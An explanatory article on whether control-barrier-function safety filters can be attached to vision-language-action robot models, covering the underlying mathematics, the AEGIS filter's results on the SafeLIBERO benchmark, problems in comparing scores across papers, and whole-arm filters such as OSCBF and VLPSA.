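# Can barrier-function safety filters scale to robot foundation models?

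## What is a barrier-function safety filter, and what is a robot foundation model?

A barrier-function safety filter is a program that runs between a robot's controller and its motors. Many times a second, it checks the controller's proposed command against a mathematical description of the safe states. If the command would take the robot out of those states, the filter changes it as little as possible to prevent that. Control engineers developed the method for cars, quadrotors and walking robots, machines whose physics they could write down. A robot foundation model is a large neural network, pretrained on broad data, that controls robots across many tasks. It may act on an instruction like "put the cup in the sink" in a kitchen that was not in its training data, and its developers cannot predict the path the arm will take. Since late 2025, researchers have attached barrier-function filters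 to such models (AEGIS is an early example), hoping to add a safety guarantee that the models lack.

### From camera images to motor commands

Most of the models at issue are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a language instruction as input and output robot actions. Newer models still broadly follow the design of π0, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2024. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) adds a network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", to a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters pretrained on images and text from the web. The action expert produces the movements. At each call, the model receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's current joint angles, and it returns the next 50 actions at once as an "action chunk". Each action is a list of numbers, for example a target angle for every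 joint. *Rho* (2026), a more recent VLA, allows up to 32 numbers per action and lets the user choose whether they represent joint angles or movements of the gripper.

The action expert builds a chunk by flow matching. It starts from random noise, predicts which direction to shift the noise to make it resemble a movement from the training data, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. π0 takes ten steps. To train the network, the developers blend a recorded demonstration with noise and penalise the squared difference between the direction it predicts and the correct one.

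Chunks exist because large models are slow. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains that one pass through the large network produces actions for many control steps. π0 can control a robot at up to 50 actions per second. At that rate, 50 actions last one second, and the model needs to run only once or a few times in that second. A faster low-level controller converts each action into motor commands. Robots usually execute a chunk open-loop, so no new image affects the movement until the model runs again. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), who built a barrier-function filter for VLAs, conclude that a check on whole chunks responds poorly to an obstacle that enters the workspace, so a filter should act on individual actions at the robot's control rate.

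The models have grown and spread since π0. Google DeepMind (2026) announced its current family on 30 July 2026. The company says Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA, controls full humanoids as well as two-armed robots. A smaller model runs on the robot itself, but according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), only a select group of trusted testers has access. The family also includes a planner that is not a VLA. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that it talks with people, breaks a job into steps and passes the movements to whichever VLA runs below it.

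Physical Intelligence lists π0.7, from April 2026, as its newest named model. In October 2026 it opened a test service that lets customers fine-tune its models and run them from the cloud on their own robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) claims that the model performs tasks absent from its training data, such as using unfamiliar kitchen appliances. These are the company's descriptions of its own products. Research on filters lags somewhat behind the newest models. Wilkinson and colleagues' September 2026 paper reports tests on π0.5, a model from April 2025.

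### Why safe demonstrations do not make a safe policy

A VLA learns mainly by imitating demonstrators, who seldom knock things over. The model picks up some of their care, but nothing in the training enforces it. The loss function of *ScaleVLA* (2026), a VLA with 552 billion parameters, averages squared error over the dimensions and time steps of the action, and π0's works on the same principle. An error of a given size therefore adds the same amount to the loss in empty air as it does beside a wine glass. The network also receives no explicit map of free space, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, so anything it has learned about obstacles comes from pixels and the demonstrators' behavior.

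Another problem is distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. Small errors take the arm to positions that no demonstrator reached, where the model has no examples to imitate. Black and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they chose their training data. Polished demonstrations alone did not teach the model to recover from mistakes, because they contain so few, so the team added a large amount of rougher data. This data teaches the model useful corrections, but it does not guarantee a minimum distance between the arm and a glass.

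Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, fine-tuned Octo, an open-source generalist policy, to play air hockey on a real robot arm. The expert demonstrations respected all the constraints, which were to keep the tool on the table surface, keep the arm from hitting the table, and keep the joints within their limits. Octo still broke the constraints heavily, and its violations grew with further training. When the researchers added a safety layer that uses a different construction from barrier functions, the robot stayed within the constraints and also scored more often. This is one task on one robot, so it cannot show how often VLAs in general violate constraints, but it does show that safe demonstrations alone do not guarantee a safe policy.

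### The barrier condition

A filter needs what the VLA lacks, an explicit model of motion and an explicit statement of what is safe. The survey by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, writes the motion as

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, a list of numbers that describes the robot and its relevant surroundings at one moment, and x' is its rate of change. The controller chooses the input u. The drift term f(x) is how the state would change with no input, for instance through momentum or gravity, and g(x) describes how strongly each input moves each part of the state. Engineers call such a system control-affine because u enters only through multiplication by g(x), never as a square or a sine.

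Next the designer picks a function h that turns any state into a single number. The safe set consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary lies where h(x) = 0. The aim is forward invariance: a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. The function h is a control barrier function, or CBF, if at every state some available input u satisfies

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The gradient ∇h(x) points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and the left side as a whole is h', the rate at which h changes when the robot applies u. On the right, α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a constant gain with units of 1/second. The condition allows h to fall, but the maximum rate at which it may fall shrinks as h approaches zero.

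This condition keeps a robot that starts in the safe set inside it. On the boundary, h is zero, so the right side is zero and h cannot decrease. Inside the set, h' ≥ −γh means that h falls no faster than exponential decay, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), which is always positive. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out of the set, h becomes negative and the right side becomes positive, so h must rise, which brings the robot back towards the set. Ames and colleagues also show that the condition is no stricter than necessary. If any controller can keep the system inside a bounded, closed safe set with a well-behaved boundary, then h meets the definition of a CBF on that set.

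Plenty of inputs may satisfy the condition at a given moment. The filter picks the one nearest to the nominal action, the action that the policy proposed. Writing that action as u_nom, the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

This is the CBF-QP. QP stands for quadratic program, which here means minimising a squared distance subject to linear constraints. Computers solve such problems quickly and reliably. The constraint is linear in u because the system is control-affine. If the nominal action u_nom already satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. If not, and there is only one constraint and no motor limits, a formula gives the solution, which is the point on the edge of the permitted region closest to u_nom.

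### A hand and a glass

Suppose a robot hand moves towards a glass, and the designer wants it to stay at least 2 cm away. The state is the distance d, the input is the approach speed v, and the motion is d' = −v. The barrier function is h = d − 2 cm, so h' = −v as well. With a gain of 10 per second, the barrier condition is −v ≥ −10h, or v ≤ 10h.

At a distance of 10 cm, h is 8 cm and the limit is 0.8 m/s, so the filter leaves a VLA command of 0.5 m/s unchanged. The filter first intervenes at 7 cm, where the limit has fallen to 0.5 m/s. From there, h shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every tenth of a second. At 5 cm, h is 3 cm and the filter cuts the command to 0.3 m/s. By 0.3 seconds after the first intervention, the hand is roughly 2.5 mm from the edge of the forbidden zone and moving slowly. Sideways motion along the glass does not change d, so in three dimensions a command of 0.3 m/s towards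 the glass and 0.2 m/s along it would pass unchanged at 5 cm.

The gain determines how early the filter slows the hand. With a gain of 2 per second, the speed limit at 10 cm is 0.16 m/s, so the hand slows long before there is any danger. With a gain of 100, the hand can keep moving at 0.5 m/s until it is 5 mm from the forbidden zone, but then it has to brake at 50 m/s², which few arms can do. A gain of 10 requires 5 m/s².

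The algebra assumes continuous correction, but real filters work in cycles. *The Safety Filter*, a review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), gives the corresponding requirement, which at a gain of 10 per second is a cycle shorter than a tenth of a second. A filter that ran only when the VLA produced a new chunk, say once a second, would be far too slow. It could approve a speed of 0.8 m/s with the hand 10 cm from the glass, and the hand would hit the glass an eighth of a second later.

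### From certificates to filters

The mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when Mitio Nagumo proved that a system without inputs stays in a set exactly when h' ≥ 0 everywhere on the boundary. Other mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970. In the 2000s, engineers introduced barrier certificates to verify hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. A barrier certificate is a function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and its rate of change proves that no trajectory crosses over. It shows that a finished system is safe but doesn't choose an input. In 2007, Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer extended the idea to choosing inputs with the first control barrier function, which required that some input keep h' ≥ 0.

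That requirement is too strict to apply throughout the safe set. The hand at 10 cm could never move to 9 cm, because h would fall, so the robot could not approach anything. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) set out the relaxed condition h' ≥ −α(h) in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* and built it into a quadratic program, continuing work that some of them had begun in a 2014 conference paper. Their main example was adaptive cruise control. The program treated the driver's chosen speed as a soft goal, which it could relax, and the distance to the car ahead as a hard constraint, so the car drove below the chosen speed when the two conflicted. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports the method's use on the VISTA F-16 jet.

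CBFs are one of several families of safety filter. Hsu and colleagues describe every filter as a combination of a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback that could keep the robot safe, and a rule for intervening. The families differ in where they do the difficult computation.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes in advance the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set, so a filter built on it interferes as little as any filter can. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the limit for the standard calculation at six variables. An arm with seven joints has fourteen, an angle and a speed for each joint.

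Predictive filters work at run time instead. In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback, such as braking to a halt, and allows the action only if the simulated robot ends up in a known safe state. Tube-based predictive control optimises a whole short plan in every cycle, with a margin for disturbances, but this takes a lot of computation for complicated robots. More recent filters use neural networks trained to estimate the danger. They work better in many dimensions, but a network's estimate doesn't guarantee safety by itself.

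A CBF takes little computation to run and intervenes smoothly, whereas a filter that switches between the policy and a fallback can make the robot jerk back and forth at the boundary of the safe set. However, a CBF's safe set may be smaller than necessary and, more seriously, there is no general method for finding h. The families of filters overlap, since the function that reachability analysis computes is itself a valid CBF where it is smooth.

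### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem behind the filter is conditional, and most disputes about filters for robot foundation models turn on one of its conditions.

- The function h is valid, meaning that an input satisfying the barrier condition really exists at every safe state. It is not enough for h to describe the hazard correctly. Hsu and colleagues give the case of a drone that has not yet hit anything but flies towards an obstacle too fast to stop. In the glass example h works because the hand's speed was the input. If the input is motor torque, it affects the distance only through acceleration, h' does not contain u, and the designer needs an extended barrier that constrains speed and distance together.
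- The dynamics f and g are known. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, extended the theory to systems whose real motion deviates from the model, so small errors need not be fatal. Filters for robot arms often treat joint speed as the input and leave torque to the low-level controller; Wilkinson and colleagues do so, and their guarantee then depends on that controller tracking the commanded speed well enough.
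- The state is accurate. If the cameras place the glass 3 cm farther away than it is, the hand will stop 2 cm short of the imagined glass, after it has hit the real one.
- The program is feasible. A single constraint with unlimited motors is easy. Near several obstacles there are many constraints, motors have limits, and a hand with objects closing in from both sides may have no speed that satisfies everything. The program then has no solution and the theorem no longer applies.
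- The robot starts in the safe set. This sounds trivial and is not, for a robot that handles things. An object on a table touches the table when the gripper closes on it, so by the filter's measure the object is unsafe at the start. Wilkinson and colleagues rely here on the weaker property that the condition pulls the system back towards the safe set.

Hsu and colleagues say that a formal guarantee specifies the conditions under which a particular system will avoid a particular class of failure. This is their answer to the common complaint that such guarantees promise an impossible "absolute safety". An engineer can write down and check those conditions for a car on a mapped motorway, but for a household robot with a VLA they may change whenever someone moves a chair.

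### Four meanings of "scale"

Model size is hardly an obstacle. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and *ScaleVLA* has 552 billion, but a filter receives the same kind of short list of numbers from either, and for a seven-joint arm its quadratic program solves for seven joint speeds in both cases. The main attraction of the approach is that the filter doesn't depend on how the policy computed its action, so "scaling" has to refer to something other than parameter count.

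Scaling can mean handling more joints. A filter that covers only the gripper won't stop the elbow from knocking a glass off the table. Covering the whole body requires constraints at many points on every link, and the filter must solve them all within one control cycle. Humanoids, which Google DeepMind's newest VLA already controls, have more links and can also fall over.

Handling more kinds of scenes is a separate demand. An engineer can measure one workcell and write h by hand, but a robot that enters an unfamiliar kitchen has to construct h from its own sensors and rebuild it as people and objects move. The assumption that the state is known accurately is hardest to satisfy in this setting.

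The number of hazards also grows. It is much harder to write a formula for "do not spill", or for the difference between a knife pointing at a child and one pointing at a chopping board, than for the distance to a glass. Tölle and colleagues, who favour explicit constraints, concede that formulating all of them for a given scene can be demanding, and they leave open how a notion of safety could carry over between robots, environments and tasks.

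Finally, scale can refer to the strength of the evidence. Simulated trials can show that a filter prevents many collisions. But a robot used around people must fail so rarely that trials of ordinary length would not reveal its failures. Hsu and colleagues warn that statistical assessments tend to miss the unlikely, extreme events on which a system's viability may depend. They base this warning on autonomous driving, where the "long tail" of such events has been a problem for years.

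## What happens when such a filter is attached to a robot foundation model?

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) attaches AEGIS, a barrier-function filter, to π0.5 without retraining it. The paper describes this as the first combination of control barrier functions with a VLA. The barrier condition needs a function h that depends on an obstacle's position and shape, and a VLA outputs neither. Most of AEGIS is therefore devoted to constructing h from an instruction and camera images, which is harder than solving the quadratic program that follows.

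### From an instruction to an ellipsoid

AEGIS first sends the user's instruction and a colour image of the scene to GLM-4.5V, a vision-language model that answers questions about images and does not control the robot. AEGIS prompts the model to name exactly one object, the one most likely to obstruct the robot during the task, and the model outputs a short name such as "milk carton". GroundingDINO, a detector that locates objects from text descriptions, then searches the image for the milk carton and returns several candidate boxes. AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence score.

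Two depth cameras, one of them behind the scene, measure the distance to each pixel in the box. AEGIS uses these distances and the cameras' known positions to convert each pixel into a point in the room. It merges the points from both views because one camera captures only the near side of a carton. The rectangular box also includes some table and background, so AEGIS deletes points outside the workspace, discards the 20% of the remaining points farthest from their centre, and keeps the largest cluster left. It then fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the whole cluster. Another ellipsoid, with semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm, represents the gripper.

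All of this happens once, at the start of an episode. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Model Already Knows* that a vision-language model is too slow to run inside the control loop, so filters of this design keep their first estimate of the obstacle until the episode ends. If somebody moves the carton during the episode, the filter uses the wrong position for it.

### A plane between the hand and the obstacle

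The distance between two ellipsoids has no simple formula. AEGIS gets around this with a flat plane that touches the hand's ellipsoid at one point. The whole hand lies on one side of the plane, so if the whole obstacle lies on the other side, the two cannot overlap. The barrier function h is the gap between the plane and the nearest point of the obstacle. In terms of the plane's unit normal n, which points away from the hand, the formula of Hu and colleagues is equivalent to

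h = n·(p_ob − p_ee) − ‖Q_ee n‖ − ‖Q_ob n‖

Here p_ee and p_ob are the centres of the hand's and the obstacle's ellipsoids, and the matrices Q_ee and Q_ob contain their semi-axes and orientations. The first term is the distance between the centres, measured along n. The other two are how far each ellipsoid extends from its centre in that direction.

Suppose the obstacle is a ball with a radius of 4 cm, its centre is 20 cm from the centre of the hand, and the hand's longest semi-axis, 12 cm, points at it. When the plane is perpendicular to the line between the two centres, h is 20 − 12 − 4 = 4 cm, which is the true gap. If the plane tilts by 30 degrees towards the hand's narrow side, h drops to 2.5 cm. At 60 degrees it is about −2 cm, although the gap is still 4 cm. A badly placed plane can only underestimate the gap, so the error is on the safe side, but it would stop the robot unnecessarily.

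AEGIS therefore treats the direction of the plane as an additional "virtual" state, which exists only in the computer. In each control cycle the quadratic program chooses the hand's velocity and the plane's rotation together, so the plane can roll around the hand as the hand passes the obstacle. If the plane is momentarily still and the hand does not rotate, the barrier condition limits the speed towards the obstacle to 10h, as it did for the glass, because Hu and colleagues also use a gain of 10 per second. At 4 cm the limit is 0.4 m/s. When the policy controls rotation too, the filter can also turn the hand's 6 cm side towards the ball, which gains 6 cm of clearance without backing the hand away.

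The program has a single linear constraint because it protects one part of the robot from one obstacle. It always has a solution, because the hand can always move away from the plane and the program contains no speed limit. The control loop ran at 20 Hz, and solving the program took 0.356 ms per step, less than 2% of the control cycle, on a computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card. This time includes correcting the command but not the naming and detection at the start.

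### The SafeLIBERO benchmark

To test the filter, Hu and colleagues added obstacles to LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The obstacles are household items such as moka pots, wine bottles, mugs and books. The resulting benchmark, SafeLIBERO, has four suites of four tasks. The Spatial suite varies where the objects stand, the Object suite varies which object the robot must fetch, the Goal suite varies the instruction, and the Long suite chains two jobs, such as putting both a soup can and a box of cream cheese in a basket. Each task comes at two levels. At Level I the obstacle is close to the object that the robot has to grasp, and at Level II it is farther away but blocks the path. Each of the 32 resulting scenarios runs for 50 episodes with slightly different object positions, for a total of 1,600.

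Hu and colleagues report the collision avoidance rate, the task success rate and the number of steps per episode. The avoidance rate is the share of episodes without a collision, and the success rate is the share in which the robot completes its task within 300 steps, or 550 in the Long suite. A robot that never moves would score 100% on avoidance and zero on success, so avoidance alone is a poor measure of performance.

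The benchmark's documentation, *SafeLIBERO*, includes the code that detects collisions. The code tracks one designated obstacle and records a collision once its displacements along the three axes add up to more than 1 mm. This rule is strict, since a nudge too small to notice counts as much as a smashed bottle. But it is also lenient, because the robot can knock over any other object, or lean on the obstacle without shifting it, and still pass.

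### What the filter changed

The table gives the results for π0.5 with control of both the position and the rotation of the hand.

| Suite | Avoidance, π0.5 alone | Avoidance, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
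| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

π0.5 disturbed the obstacle in 83% of episodes without a filter and in 31% with AEGIS. The higher avoidance rate on the *VLSA* project page, 77.85%, comes from an easier setting where the policy can shift the hand but not rotate it. In that setting, AEGIS raised avoidance from 18.7% to 77.9% and success from 50.9% to 68.1%.

Task success rises even though the filter overrides the policy's commands. Hu and colleagues explain that a collision often ruins the task, because the arm knocks the obstacle over and it then lies in front of the object that the robot was supposed to pick up. They saw this most often in the Object suite at Level I, where the obstacle and the object stand close together.

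*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists separate scores for SafeLIBERO's two levels in the setting without rotation. In the Object suite, AEGIS raised success from 36.5% to 84.0% at Level I, but only from 71.0% to 76.5% at Level II. In one Level I task, π0.5 alone disturbed the obstacle in every episode and never finished, but with AEGIS it finished 74% of the time. SafeLIBERO puts obstacles where the policy will hit them, so these gains would be smaller in a room where the policy seldom hits anything.

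On the Long suite, by contrast, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that a robot sometimes avoids the obstacle but then fails the task, because the detour has taken it to positions that are rare in its training data.

The averages also don't measure the safe-success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without a collision. With 68.9% avoidance and 67.5% success, that rate could be anywhere from 36.4% to 67.5%. Hu and colleagues do not report it, but others who later ran their code put it at about half of all episodes.

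### A theorem and 500 collisions

Theorem 1 in the paper guarantees that the end effector (the robot's hand) never collides with the obstacle if perception is accurate, the ellipsoids enclose the real objects, and the plane separates the two ellipsoids at the start. Yet 31.1% of episodes, roughly 500 of the 1,600, ended with a disturbed obstacle.

Hu and colleagues mainly blame perception. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, or the detector put the right one in the wrong place. Sometimes the cleaning step removed too many points, making the ellipsoid too small. For example, the neck of a wine bottle is far from the centre of the point cloud and may be among the 20% of points that AEGIS removes, in which case the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points leaves the top of the bottle unprotected. They also give a cause that the theorem doesn't cover. AEGIS protects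 only the hand, so the forearm or elbow can hit the obstacle even when the filter works as designed.

As evidence that the barrier works, the paper plots h over time as the robot approaches an obstacle, and h stays above zero throughout. Because AEGIS calculates h from the estimated ellipsoids, the plot shows that the program enforced its constraint, but not that the robot missed the bottle.

The paper does not break down the collisions by cause, but later work gives some indication. Wilkinson and colleagues ran AEGIS with the correct obstacle name supplied in every episode, and 27.0% of episodes still had a collision. They also changed other parts of the test, so the comparison is rough, but wrong names do not seem to be the main problem. English and colleagues tested their own filter, which also protects only the hand, using obstacle positions taken directly from the simulator. Collisions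 still occurred in about 17% of episodes. They point to the unprotected arm links and to ellipsoids that underestimate the clearance some shapes need. Better cameras would probably prevent many of the 500 collisions, but not all.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

SafeLIBERO quickly became the usual test for filters on VLAs, but putting every published avoidance rate in one list would be misleading, as the scores for AEGIS itself show. Wilkinson and colleagues ran AEGIS as a baseline for VLPSA, their filter for the whole arm. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, did the same for a shield that covers several arm links. Park and colleagues, whose own filter KNOWS reads the robot's current target from inside the VLA, built an imitation of AEGIS that is given the exact outline of the obstacle at the start.

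| Test of AEGIS | What differs | Avoidance, π0.5 alone | Avoidance, filtered | Task success, filtered | Safe-success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Original test | 17.1% | 68.9% | 67.5% | Not reported |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Correct obstacle names, new collision check, altered success criteria, 100 Hz | 23.1% | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Another model names the obstacle | 16.6% | 69.3% | 64.9% | 49.8% |
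| Park and colleagues | Imitation of AEGIS, exact outline, contact with any non-target obstacle counts | 17.7% | 79.2% | 70.4% | 59.4% |

The last row averages Park and colleagues' results for each suite at Levels I and II. It leaves out the third level they added, which has moving obstacles.

All four groups found that the filter raises avoidance by 50 to 62 percentage points, so the main effect does not depend on one team's code or scoring. But the avoidance rate for nearly the same filter ranges from 69% to 79% across groups, so a score of 75% in a new filter's own paper would not show whether it is better than AEGIS.

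The spread is partly due to differences in how studies define a collision. Agarwal and Raghunathan kept the 1 mm rule so that their results would be comparable, but they note that the obstacle can move that far without the robot touching it. Wilkinson and colleagues found that MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the benchmark, may register a collision across a visible gap, because it calculates contact with simplified shapes that can be larger than the visible objects. They therefore count an episode as a collision only if the visible shapes overlap or the obstacle moves without any recorded contact. Of the collisions that the simulator recorded for the unfiltered policy, 89% met this stricter definition, compared with 41% for VLPSA. When Wilkinson and colleagues went back to the 1 mm rule, every statistically clear difference between the methods remained, which suggests that the definition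 affects the scores more than it affects how methods rank within one study.

The collision rate in the table also counts every collision the same, no matter how hard the robot hits the obstacle. Agarwal and Raghunathan replayed their episodes and measured how far the obstacle had moved. The median was about 15 cm in the unfiltered policy's collisions and about 3 cm in those that still occurred with their multi-link shield.

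Wilkinson and colleagues also ran every controller at 100 Hz, five times the original rate, which gives a filter more chances to correct the hand as it approaches an obstacle. They average step counts over successful episodes only, so their counts look far lower than those of Hu and colleagues for the same policy.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses AEGIS as a baseline on a different VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, after fine-tuning that model on collision-free demonstrations from SafeLIBERO. The filter therefore starts with a safer policy than it would with a π0.5 that was never trained with these obstacles.

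A single table can also mix test conditions. English and colleagues report 82.8% avoidance for their method, which corrects an action chunk while the model is still generating it, and 77.9% for AEGIS. Their AEGIS scores match the published scores for the setting without rotation in every suite, so they appear to come from the earlier paper. AEGIS had to locate obstacles with its cameras in those tests, while the new method received obstacle positions from the simulator. The 4.9-point difference may therefore reflect better control or just better information about where the obstacles were.

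Small differences in avoidance rate call for caution even under identical rules. Wilkinson and colleagues give a margin of about two percentage points for each overall rate, which assumes that the 1,600 episodes are independent. Agarwal and Raghunathan argue that episodes from the same scene resemble each other, so they use the 32 scene averages as their sample, which leaves far fewer independent observations.

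### On a real arm

Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a physical Franka Panda, a seven-joint arm fitted with a two-finger gripper and two stereo cameras. They used π0.5-DROID, a version of the model trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot demonstrations. Their hardware matched the set-up used to record those demonstrations, so they could run the model without fine-tuning it. The policy ran at 15 Hz and the low-level controller at 1,000 Hz. They tested two tasks, one of which was putting a cup in a bowl, with two obstacle arrangements for each.

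According to the paper, the unfiltered policy ran into the obstacles, while AEGIS identified them, built its barrier from the external camera's depth data and steered the arm around them. The evidence is a video. Hu and colleagues report no trial count, collision rate or success rate for the real arm, only that performance was consistent with the simulation. The video shows that the whole chain, from the instruction to the corrected command, can work outside a simulator. We don't know how often it works, or how much worse perception becomes with real depth cameras, which struggle with shiny and transparent objects. Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles and protection of the whole arm to future work.

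Agarwal and Raghunathan counted the episodes in which a small SO-101 arm touched an obstacle. With their multi-link shield, this happened in 3 of 16 episodes, compared with 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed the task in 11 episodes with the shield and 13 without. Sixteen episodes are enough to show a large effect, but too few to estimate a failure rate precisely.

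## Can the filter protect the whole robot fast enough?

AEGIS guards only the robot's hand, so the forearm, the elbow and anything the hand is carrying can still knock things over. To protect all of these, a filter has to check hundreds of points in every control cycle, which may last only a few milliseconds. Some methods become impossible beyond a few joints, while others take little more computation for a whole arm than for a hand.

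### Which computations grow

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability becomes impossible to compute for a whole robot. The standard calculation lays a grid over all possible states and works out, for each cell, whether the robot can still avoid failure from there. With 100 points per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give 10^12. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) estimates that a six-variable grid of about this size takes several terabytes, even with only one number stored per point. A seven-joint arm has at least 14 variables, which means 10^28 cells. Better hardware barely helps, because each additional variable requires 100 times the memory. The number of commands to compare at each cell also grows exponentially with the number of joints. With ten possible speeds per joint, a seven-joint arm has ten million possible commands.

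A CBF-QP needs no such grid because it considers only the robot's current state. Each protected point adds one linear constraint:

∇h(y_i)·J_i(q)v + ∂h/∂t ≥ −αh(y_i)

Here y_i is the position of point i, q is the list of joint angles and v is the list of joint speeds. The Jacobian matrix J_i converts joint speeds into the velocity of that point. The term ∂h/∂t accounts for obstacles that move by themselves. Doubling the number of points doubles the number of constraints, but for a seven-joint arm the program still has seven unknowns.

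Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, measured the speed of their filter, OSCBF, using a simulated Franka Panda arm and a small desktop computer. With 168 constraints covering collisions, joint limits and workspace boundaries, the filter ran at about 3,200 Hz when it commanded joint speeds. It ran at 1,900 Hz when it commanded motor torques and calculated the full physics of fast motion.

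The next test added clutter. The model represents the arm as 21 spheres and needs one constraint for each pair of arm and obstacle spheres, so 50 single-sphere obstacles produce 1,050 constraints. The speed version still ran at well over 100 Hz. But each additional obstacle sphere adds 21 constraints, so the total grows quickly if each obstacle needs many spheres to represent its shape.

OSCBF also changes what "closest to the nominal action" means. A seven-joint arm can swing its elbow while its hand stays still. A filter that minimises the change in joint speeds may push the hand off course when a small elbow movement would have been enough. OSCBF instead minimises

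‖W_o J(v − v_nom)‖² + ‖W_j N(v − v_nom)‖²

The first term is the change in the hand's motion. The matrix N isolates the motion that leaves the hand where it is, and the second term is the change in that motion. The designer uses the weights W_o and W_j to choose which of the two motions the filter preserves more strictly.

### One barrier for the whole scene

VLPSA, which a group at Caltech published in September 2026, computes a single function h for everything in the scene and evaluates it at each point on the arm. It therefore doesn't need a separate constraint for every pair of arm part and obstacle, and adding obstacles changes h without adding constraints.

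The first step is to build an occupancy map, a three-dimensional grid whose cells are either free or occupied. On the real robot, Wilkinson and colleagues built it from two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. A cell's estimated probability of being occupied rises when a sensor detects a surface there and falls when a sensor's line of sight passes through it. The system has to delete the arm from the map, or the filter would treat it as an obstacle. It also clears the object to be picked up and the place to put it, because the filter would otherwise prevent the robot from touching either.

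The second step turns the map into a barrier function. The distance to the nearest obstacle seems the natural choice, but it has kinks. Midway between two walls, the nearest wall switches from one to the other, and the direction in which distance increases reverses. The barrier condition contains the gradient of h, which doesn't exist at such a kink. VLPSA instead solves Poisson's equation in the free space:

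∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with f < 0, and h = 0 on every obstacle surface

The same equation describes the steady temperature of a room that is heated throughout while its walls and furniture are held at zero degrees. The air temperature is above zero everywhere between the surfaces and falls smoothly to zero at each one. For two walls 40 cm apart and a suitable constant f, the solution at x cm from one wall is h = x(40 − x)/40. Close to either wall, h is almost equal to the distance from that wall. In the middle, h has a smooth maximum of 10 cm, while the distance function has a sharp peak of 20 cm. The solution is smooth for obstacles of any shape, so the designer doesn't have to approximate a chair with ellipsoids.

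The third step is to choose the points. Checking a finite number of them doesn't by itself protect the surface in between. Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026) fixed this in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, the April paper on which VLPSA builds. They spread the points so that every part of the arm's surface lies within a distance ε of one of them, and they enlarge every obstacle by ε before solving Poisson's equation. A point outside the enlarged obstacle is at least ε from the real one, so the surface within ε of that point can't touch it. Wider spacing means fewer constraints but larger obstacles, and at the widest spacings they tried, the obstacles took up so much of the workspace that the program sometimes had no solution.

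When the robot grasps an object, a detector supplies a box around it. VLPSA expands the box by the largest distance the object could slip in the grip and covers the box with additional points. It trims the box as the sensors observe empty space inside. The guarantee then covers the object too, provided that the object stays inside the box and the box overlaps no obstacle at the start.

Finally, the filter has to follow the VLA's plan. It connects the actions in a chunk into a continuous path and solves for joint speeds that bring the hand back to that path. The program may relax this goal, with a penalty, but not the barrier constraints.

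### Two grids

Solving Poisson's equation also requires a grid, but the grid covers physical space, so it has three dimensions however many joints the robot has. Halving the grid spacing gives eight times as many cells. In Wilkinson and colleagues' tests of a cube 2.4 m wide on an RTX 4090 graphics card, computation time rose roughly in proportion to the number of cells.

| Grid spacing | Cells | Poisson solve | QP | Total |
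|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 0.5 million | 3.44 ms | 0.72 ms | 6.5 ms |
| 2 cm | 1.7 million | 9.12 ms | 0.76 ms | 23.1 ms |
| 1 cm | 13.8 million | 91.8 ms | 0.61 ms | 262 ms |
| 0.5 cm | 111 million | 724 ms | 0.59 ms | 2,059 ms |
| 3 cm, with 1 cm near the task | 0.6 million | 4.75 ms | 1.35 ms | 8.5 ms |

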